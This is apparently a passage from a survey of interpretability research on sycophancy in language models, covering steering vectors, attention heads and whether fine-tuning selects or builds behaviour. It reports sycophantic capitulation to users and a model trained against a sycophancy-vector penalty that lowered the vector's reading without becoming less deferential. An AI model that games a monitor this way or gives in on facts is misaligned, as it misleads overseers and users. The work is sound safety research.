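The layer-0 activations in the persona-curvature data provide a check on how much the choice of words matters. At that layer, an activation is just the token's starting vector, before any block has acted on it. The adapters don't change these vectors, so any shift must come from the choice of words. Even there, the fine-tuning shifts were 1.155 times as large as the prompt shifts, and the arrangement of the prompt shifts correlated with that of the weight updates at 0.52. The near-equal sizes at layer 16 are therefore weak evidence that training and prompting change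 the model's processing by the same amount, since two models that write equally kind answers would show much the same result.

The user's tokens are the same in every condition, so comparing activations there controls for differences in wording. On these tokens, the adapter's shift is a quarter the size of the prompt's and only weakly aligned with it. The link between weights and activations remains ($r = 0.917$), but the similarity between training and prompting mostly disappears. This control may be too strict, because a trait that affects how a model writes need not show while it reads a question, whereas a system prompt can affect every token after it.

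A student project at Stanford separated the two causes directly. It trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions in which the user first states a wrong answer as their belief. One version of the reward counted only correct answers. Another also subtracted a penalty based on a second model's 0-to-100 score for how far the reasoning deferred to the user. A final version added a penalty for the projection of the answer's activations onto a sycophancy persona vector at layer 20. The table shows the changes on 200 new questions.

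| Reward | Judge's score | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | −2.97 | −0.06 |
| With the judge's penalty, first run | −4.43 | +0.29 |
| With the judge's penalty, second run | −7.48 | +0.22 |
| With both penalties | −1.69 | −2.76 |

With the judge's penalty, the answers became less deferential according to the judge and more sycophantic according to the vector. The rise in the projection is small, about a tenth of the normal variation between questions, but it appeared in both runs. To find its source, let $m(\theta, y)$ be the average projection when a model with weights $\theta$ reads answers $y$. The total change then splits into two parts:

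$$m(\theta_{\text{ft}}, y_{\text{ft}}) - m(\theta_0, y_0) = \underbrace{m(\theta_0, y_{\text{ft}}) - m(\theta_0, y_0)}_{\text{different text}} + \underbrace{m(\theta_{\text{ft}}, y_{\text{ft}}) - m(\theta_0, y_{\text{ft}})}_{\text{different weights, same text}}$$

In the first run, the shift along the sycophancy vector was +0.32 when the original model read the trained model's answers and +0.29 when the trained model read them. The text accounts for the whole rise, and the weights contribute −0.03, indistinguishable from zero. So the training didn't teach the model to hide sycophancy in its activations while writing innocent text. The judge's scores didn't match the vector's on the same text, perhaps because the vector came from open-ended opinion questions, under prompts to please the user, while the judge looked only for deference to a stated belief.

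When the reward also penalised the projection, the projection fell by 2.76, of which 2.01 came from the text and 0.75 from the weights. The judge's score hardly changed. The model had learned to write answers that scored low on the vector without being noticeably less deferential. This is a reason not to treat a projection as a measure of behaviour once a model has been trained against it.

The split also depends on which model's answers are held fixed. Suppose the original model scores 0 on its own answers and 3 on the trained model's answers, while the trained model scores 1 on the original model's answers and 5 on its own. The total change, with each model scored on its own answers, is 5. The weights account for 2 of that change when measured on the trained model's answers, but only 1 when measured on the original model's. Scoring both models on both sets of answers shows how much this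 choice matters.

Several results in earlier sections avoid the confound because the researchers compared models on the same text. Minder and colleagues used ordinary web pages, and Blank and colleagues measured at the marker just before the answer. The persona-curvature team could do something similar with little extra work, since they already run each finished answer through the model a second time to record its activations. They could run one fixed set of answers through the plain, prompted and adapted models. If the cosine between training and prompting stayed near 0.60, the similarity would be in how the model processes text as well as in what it writes.

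## What a matching direction says about where a behaviour is encoded

Even if training and prompting shift the activations in the same direction, it may still be unclear where the model encodes the trait. The claim that a direction or a set of weights encodes a behaviour can mean any of four things, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The direction predicts the behaviour | Compare the activation's component along it with what the model does on new examples |
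| The direction can cause the behaviour | Add it and see whether the behaviour appears |
| The behaviour normally runs through the direction | Remove the component along it from an ordinary run and see whether the behaviour disappears |
| Particular weights store the behaviour | Restore only those weights to their original values and see whether the behaviour disappears |

Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the next. Suppose a model flatters the user whenever $a + b$ is greater than 1, where $a$ and $b$ are numbers in its activations. On ordinary prompts, $a$ is either 0 or 2, and $b$ is always 0. The model also stores the result of this comparison in a third number, $c$, which no later layer uses.

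Here $c$ predicts flattery perfectly, but changing $c$ doesn't affect it. Adding 2 to $b$ makes the model flatter everyone, although ordinary flattery depends on $a$ and not on $b$. An earlier layer computes $a$, so fine-tuning could increase flattery by changing that layer's weights or by lowering the threshold in a later layer.

### Different weight updates with the same average shift

The fine-tuning shift reveals little about which weights changed. Take a layer with two equally common inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and three possible updates:

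$$\Delta W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \Delta W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \Delta W_3 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 3 & -3 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Update | Shift for (1, 0) | Shift for (0, 1) | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\Delta W_1$ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| $\Delta W_2$ | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| $\Delta W_3$ | (1, 3) | (1, −3) | (1, 0) |

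All three updates give the same steering vector, but only the first has the same effect on both inputs. Adding a matrix to an update leaves the average shift unchanged if that matrix maps the average input to zero. For a square matrix with 3,584 rows, the average shift imposes 3,584 constraints on about 12.8 million entries.

Even measuring the shift in the output for every input may not show which layer was updated. Suppose two successive layers multiply by $W_1$ and then $W_2$, and both matrices start as the identity. Changing either one to $I + \Delta W$ gives the output $(I + \Delta W)x$ for every input $x$. Telling the two cases apart would require measuring the activations between the layers.

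### A sycophancy vector and true statements

A vector that reduces sycophancy may do so by making the model disagree more in general. Buchan (2026) tested this in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* by presenting both sides of 25 topics to Llama 3 8B Instruct in separate conversations. If the model agrees both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats, it is probably deferring to the user. It isn't deferring if it agrees that the Earth is round but not that it is flat.

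The steering vector was the mean activation just before the model disagreed minus the mean activation just before it agreed. On topics where the model had agreed with both sides, adding the vector cut agreement by 89%. It also cut agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%. A test using only false statements would not have shown this, because the model already rejected nearly all of them.

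The two kinds of agreement started from similar rates (93% and 96%), so Buchan concludes that they differ in how easily steering can change them. But rates near 100% can look similar even when the model's confidence differs greatly. Cutting agreement from 93% to 10% takes a shift of about 4.8 in log-odds. The same shift would only reduce agreement from 99.9% to 89%, and 20 answers per statement are too few to distinguish 99.9% from 99%. A uniform push towards "no" might therefore explain much of the difference.

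The two kinds of agreement were distinguishable in the activations, which varied along largely different directions for each kind. The similarity between the two sets of directions was 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.32 when Buchan split the same activations at random. But the steering vector overlapped about equally with both sets, so it couldn't target just one kind.

The model agreed with both sides only when the prompt told it to act as a friend in a casual conversation. Under a neutral prompt, agreement on those topics fell from 93% to 5% without steering. At half its original strength, the vector reduced agreement with true statements from 100% to 70% under the neutral prompt, compared with a drop of only 3% under the casual prompt. A vector's side effects can therefore be worst where there is no sycophancy to remove.

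### Nearly unrelated vectors with similar effects

A vector can also reduce sycophancy without being built from data about sycophancy. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) took the Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge vectors, three of the role vectors that Lu and colleagues had extracted by having models play characters. They added each one to Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B as the models answered philosophy questions from users who had stated an opinion. For comparison, they used contrastive activation addition to build a targeted vector from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers.

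The main measure was the log-probability of the sycophantic answer minus that of the other answer. The random vectors in the table have the same length as the role vectors.

| Model | Vector | Change in log-probability gap | Change in sycophantic answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Targeted | −0.88 | −8.9 |
| Gemma | Three roles, average | −0.60 | −9.2 |
| Gemma | Ten random vectors, average | −0.15 | +3.0 |
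| Qwen | Targeted | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Qwen | Three roles, average | −1.93 | −13.0 |
| Qwen | Ten random vectors, average | −0.76 | −1.6 |

On the main measure, the role vectors achieved 68% of the targeted vector's effect on Gemma and 98% on Qwen. By a count of sycophantic answers, they achieved 103% on Gemma and 62% on Qwen. The Gemma result is better evidence that the roles' directions matter, because random vectors had a substantial and highly variable effect on Qwen's log-probabilities.

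The cosine similarity between each role vector and the targeted vector was at most 0.17 in absolute value. A first-order approximation shows how such different vectors can have the same effect. If $g$ is the gradient of the log-probability gap with respect to the activation, adding a small vector $v$ changes the gap by about $g \cdot v$. With $g = (1, 1)$, the vectors $(-2, 0)$ and $(0, -2)$ are at right angles, and both lower the gap by about 2. In a space with thousands of dimensions, fixing $g \cdot v$ fixes only the component of $v$ along $g$, and the rest of $v$ can vary freely.

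*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same problem for five traits in two models, where many geometrically distinct vectors had equivalent effects on behaviour. It concludes that behaviour alone can't justify the claim that a vector represents a particular concept.

Kelkar and colleagues acknowledge that the role vectors may still work through the same later computation as the targeted vector. Comparing how the two kinds of vector shift later layers would help to settle this. The role names are a poor guide to what the vectors do. The Scientist and Contrarian vectors also reduced sycophancy in both models, but Gemma had to be steered towards these roles and Qwen away from them.

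Unlike Buchan's vector, the targeted vector did no visible damage to factual answers. Qwen stated the correct fact in response to all 16 true and false claims that Kelkar and colleagues tried, as it did with the Skeptic and Judge vectors. But their AI grader looked only for the correct fact, and gave credit even when the model also agreed with a false claim. Buchan instead counted whether the model said yes or no. The models and the data behind the vectors also differed, so the two results don't conflict.

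### Predicting capitulation before the reply

In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a direction that predicts when Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B will give in. Each model answered trivia questions and then faced pushback such as "Are you sure?" or a claim of expertise. When the first answer was correct, Qwen switched to a wrong one in 41.8% of cases and Llama in 43.1%.

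They recorded the activation at the last token before the second answer. For each question on which the model sometimes gave in and sometimes held firm, they subtracted the average activation when it held firm from the average when it gave in. They then averaged these differences over questions and tested the resulting direction on questions that weren't used to compute it.

They scored each direction by AUROC, the probability that a random case of giving in lies further along the direction than a random case of holding firm. Chance is 0.5, and they had set 0.70 as the minimum for a usable direction. The best layer reached 0.58 in Qwen and 0.55 in Llama. The same procedure detected whether a prompt contained pushback with a perfect 1.00, so it can find a direction when there is a strong one.

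Testing the direction on new questions was essential. In a pilot with 52 examples, it scored 0.81 on the data used to compute it but 0.53 on new questions. Each example contributes to its own group's mean, so it tends to lie on that group's side even if the labels are random. When there are far more dimensions than examples, this effect alone can make a meaningless direction look useful.

Steering at a given point in the model doesn't always require a predictive direction there, although Aamir and Bin Adil call one a prerequisite. In the flattery example, $b$ is always 0, so it predicts nothing, yet adding to it causes flattery. Aamir and Bin Adil's result limits what one can read from these activations, but they ran no steering experiments, so it doesn't show what changing the activations would do.

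### Why other studies find strong directions

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, trained linear classifiers to detect the same kind of capitulation. The best one reached 99.6% accuracy on the residual stream of Gemma 3 4B. The main reason for the gap is probably when they read the activations. Their example dialogues include the second answer, which often begins with an apology. This allows a version of the text confound, in which a classifier can succeed by recognising a capitulation the model has already written.

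In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) also read the activations after the reply. They separated factual sycophancy (giving in on facts) from opinion sycophancy (adopting the user's opinions). In Gemma 3 12B, the two steering vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and each worked on both behaviours. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine similarity was −0.11. The opinion vector changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 percentage points over the range of strengths they tried, while the factual vector changed it by 19.

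So directions read after the reply can still cause the behaviour, and the text confound can't be the whole explanation. Model size may also matter, since these models are several times larger than Aamir and Bin Adil's. Buchan predicted agreement before the reply in an 8-billion-parameter model, with an AUROC of 0.81 on new topics. But those topics mixed true and false statements, so the classifier could have scored well by detecting whether a statement was true. Aamir and Bin Adil avoided this problem by comparing replies to the same question.

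Whether one direction is enough also depends on the model and the form of sycophancy. In Llama, Baez and colleagues reduced opinion sycophancy to 7% by setting the strengths of their two vectors separately, compared with 14% using one combined vector. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling* gives up on a single direction altogether. It starts from the differences between activations on 200 sycophantic prompts and their honest counterparts, and finds the 100 or 150 directions along which these differences vary most. With $\Pi$ for the projection onto those directions and $\mu$ for the mean difference, the steered activation is

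$$\tilde h = \mu + \beta^2\,\Pi(h - \mu) + \beta\,(I - \Pi)(h - \mu)$$

At $\beta = 1$ nothing changes. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, raising $\beta$ generally made the answers more honest and lowering it made them more sycophantic. The average rank correlation between $\beta$ and honesty was 0.92 over nine combinations of model and test. The correlation for contrastive activation addition on the same models was −0.12, so a stronger vector often had the wrong effect.

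This control in both directions is compatible with Aamir and Bin Adil's failure to find a single direction. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* rescales the whole activation, some parts more than others, so it doesn't need one direction that separates sycophantic from honest replies. Expanding the formula also gives a constant term that subtracts part of $\mu$ when $\beta$ is above 1, so the method includes some ordinary steering. The paper makes no claim about the mechanism, and its results show only that the rescaling and steering together can control the behaviour.

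Another approach is to choose directions whose strength follows the strength of the behaviour. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) rewrites a neutral answer step by step towards and away from sycophancy, then discards features that don't rise or fall steadily across these steps. The paper reports better control than standard steering. Its filter may remove features that happen to differ between two sets of texts but don't track sycophancy.

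### Attention heads as a route

The signal may also be easier to control before it mixes with other signals in the residual stream. When Genadi and colleagues added their classifiers' directions to the residual stream, sycophancy rose slightly in Gemma instead of falling. Steering a few attention heads in the middle layers worked better. The table gives the percentage of initially correct answers that the model abandoned after the user objected.

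| Steering | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| Residual stream | 41.2 | 44.2 |
| Selected attention heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| Random directions in attention heads | 45.1 | 42.7 |

Steering attention heads improved Llama by 27 points, but random directions account for 9 of those. Steering the residual stream did no better than random directions. The heads whose activations best predicted sycophancy paid most attention to the user's objection and the model's own apology. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) is consistent with this, having already traced sycophancy to a limited set of heads and compared how they attend to sentences that challenge the model.

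Steering individual attention heads would also test Buchan's result. If the residual stream mixes deference with factual agreement, steering the right heads should reduce one without reducing the other. If the two become distinct only as the model writes its answer, steering heads at a single layer shouldn't separate them.

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, found heads that affect persona more generally. They computed persona vectors for six traits, including sycophancy, at every layer of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In each model, the residual stream vectors changed direction abruptly after one attention block, in layer 20 of Qwen and layer 14 of Llama. They scored each head in that block by the dot product between its contribution to the persona vector and the whole block's persona vector. The same three heads, which they call *style modulation heads*,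 scored highest for all six traits.

Steering only these heads gave the best balance of trait strength and coherence in 11 of 12 comparisons on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. In the other three Llama comparisons, which tested adding evil, sycophancy and hallucination, steering the residual stream just after attention worked better.

They also tested whether the model normally uses such heads to express personas. They used a system prompt to ask Qwen for a trait and set the outputs of high-scoring heads to zero, first in layer 20 and then also in layers 15 and 19. The trait scores fell sharply, while coherence and general knowledge held steady. Zeroing random heads did not have this effect. So the evidence that the heads are necessary covers a somewhat larger set than the three that are enough for steering.

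These heads serve both the sycophantic and the humorous persona, so they can't be what distinguishes the two. They seem to carry information for both, and the difference must lie in that information. The removal test also used only prompted personas. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens, so removing them could prevent the system prompt's instructions from reaching the answer. A model fine-tuned to be sycophantic has no such instruction to copy, and its sycophancy might not depend on these heads. In Gemma 3 12B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, Izawa and colleagues found style modulation heads in several layers instead of one.

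Even the normal route may not be where the weights store the behaviour, or where editing them works best. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested whether edits to facts work best where causal tracing locates them. Causal tracing corrupts the input, then restores the original activations at one place to see whether the correct answer returns. The tracing results explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in how well the edits worked, beyond what the choice of layer explained. Glass and colleagues' results also suggest this, since their models recovered a suppressed behaviour while the original weight edit stayed almost intact.

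### Steering vectors and correct prompts

If steering works by recreating what a prompt does, the prompt's activation should also work when inserted in the same place. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested this by having a Qwen model put verbs into the past tense and a Llama model translate English into Spanish. They used correct prompts, which contained examples of the task with the right answers, and shuffled prompts, which contained the same words with the answers mixed up.

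They ran each model on the shuffled prompt and tried to restore the right answer by changing the activation at the last token. Each effect below is a fraction of the gain from inserting the correct prompt's activations at the chosen layer and every later layer.

| Change to the last token | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt's activation, at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector, at its usual strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
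| Steering vector, scaled to the natural difference | 0.007 | 0.017 |

The natural difference is the distance between the activations for the correct and shuffled prompts at that layer. The vectors that changed the answer were 77 times as long as this in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama, so they pushed the activations much farther than the correct prompt does.

The direction mattered more in Llama than in Qwen. In Llama, other vectors of the same length had little or no positive effect. In Qwen, three other structured vectors, including one for a different task, worked slightly better than the right one (0.61 to 0.67).

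The one-layer insertion failed because the shuffled examples stay in the prompt, where later layers can read them again and overwrite the inserted activation. A correct prompt also affects many tokens and layers at once, so a single activation may not be enough to reproduce its effect. Shih and colleagues tested only one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there, so their result doesn't show that persona vectors are equally unnatural. It is still a reason to report a vector's length relative to the shift it is meant to imitate. Cao and colleagues, for example, needed a vector three times as long as the fine-tuning shift.

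Shih and colleagues also describe an edit that does replace a value the model uses. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder 7B to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state is a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. They changed the activation at a written state so that the hidden bit flipped, but left the text unchanged.

On two versions of the task, the model went on to the state that follows from the edited bit in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same rank. When the researchers changed the next move, the outcome changed accordingly. The model must therefore have been computing from the edited value, because a push towards a fixed answer would have given the same outcome whatever the move.

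A steering vector for the first version of the task also produced the intended next state in 64% of new cases. The vector and the successful edit led to similar answers, but at most 13.4% of the vector's squared length lay in the 16 dimensions that the edit used, so the vector mostly changed other dimensions.

### One vector that brings out two behaviours

A vector's effect also depends on the weights that process it. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, trained models on documents about fictional characters who each had two unrelated behaviours. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. After this training, the models showed neither behaviour. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on examples of one behaviour, such as the rubber-duck style, and measured the other.

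Across three characters and two models, the second behaviour appeared in 23% to 93% of answers. It never appeared in models that had the second stage of training without the documents. When the second stage taught Qwen3.5 9B a similar behaviour that the documents hadn't described, it appeared in at most 10% of answers. The links could form chains. After training on separate documents about a character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky, a model fine-tuned only on the rubber-duck style recommended whisky in 64% of answers.

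Steering could replace the second stage. Hahm and colleagues extracted a persona vector for the first behaviour and added it to a Qwen3.5 9B model that had read the documents. The steered model showed the second behaviour in up to 60%, 90% and 70% of answers for the three characters. Steering the original model towards the first behaviour didn't produce the second.

The two behaviours' vectors might have overlapped, so the researchers extracted a vector for the second behaviour and removed its component from the first vector. The second behaviour still appeared in up to 70%, 80% and 60% of answers. These are the highest rates across many layers and steering strengths, and the effect appeared only within limited ranges of both. The researchers removed the overlap only at the layer where they steered, so later layers could still turn the remaining vector into a shift towards the second behaviour.

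That is probably what happens, and if so, the vector doesn't contain the link between rubber ducks and friendship. The document training put the link into the weights, where it had no visible effect until something activated it. Comparing average behaviour before and after that training would have shown almost no difference.

### Selecting or building

These results are relevant to whether training mostly selects among directions the model already has or builds new computation, two views that lead to different predictions. Hahm and colleagues start from a version of the first view, which they credit to Marks and colleagues. In this version, the model learns a range of personas in pretraining, and fine-tuning it on one behaviour selects a persona that has that behaviour, so the model also takes on the persona's other behaviours.

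| Test | If training selects | If training builds |
|---|---|---|
| Train a constant vector in the original model | It can produce the behaviour | Even the best vector fails |
| Add the fine-tuned model's shift to the original model | The behaviour tends to appear | Little happens, because the original weights can't use the shift |
| Look for unintended changes | They follow associations the model already had | They can follow associations found only in the new data |
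| Edit the internal value that the trained model uses | The same edit works in the original model | It works only after training |

Selection explains the constant-vector results well. If adding a vector makes the original model show a trait, the original weights must already contain the computation that turns the vector into behaviour. The role-vector results also fit selection, since the models could produce a sceptic's answers before anyone tried to reduce sycophancy. Selection is therefore the better default explanation for traits a model can already show when prompted.

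Training more plausibly builds new computation when the behaviour requires something the model doesn't already have. Training on the documents about Ducky created an association that steering couldn't elicit from the original model, and constant vectors did worse at reproducing fictional people than at improving existing skills. Shih and colleagues' state-tracking model had to learn what arbitrary letters meant and how each move changed the hidden bit, though it may have combined this new computation with an existing general ability to keep track of things.

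In the couplings experiment, training on the documents first builds a link, and then later training, a prompt or a steering vector selects the character. A single fine-tune could do both at once, which may be why one constant vector often recovers much of an effect but not all of it.

The constant-vector test cannot settle where a behaviour is encoded, whether the vector succeeds or fails. A vector can fail even if fine-tuning built nothing new, because the model may select different existing directions for different inputs. A vector can also succeed even if fine-tuning did something else, just as $b$ can cause flattery that the model normally produces through $a$. For a model fine-tuned to be sycophantic, one would need to train the best constant vector in the original model and also reset the fine-tuned weights to their original values one component at a time. Training the vector would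 show whether the original model could already produce the behaviour, and resetting the weights would show which of the changes the behaviour now depends on.
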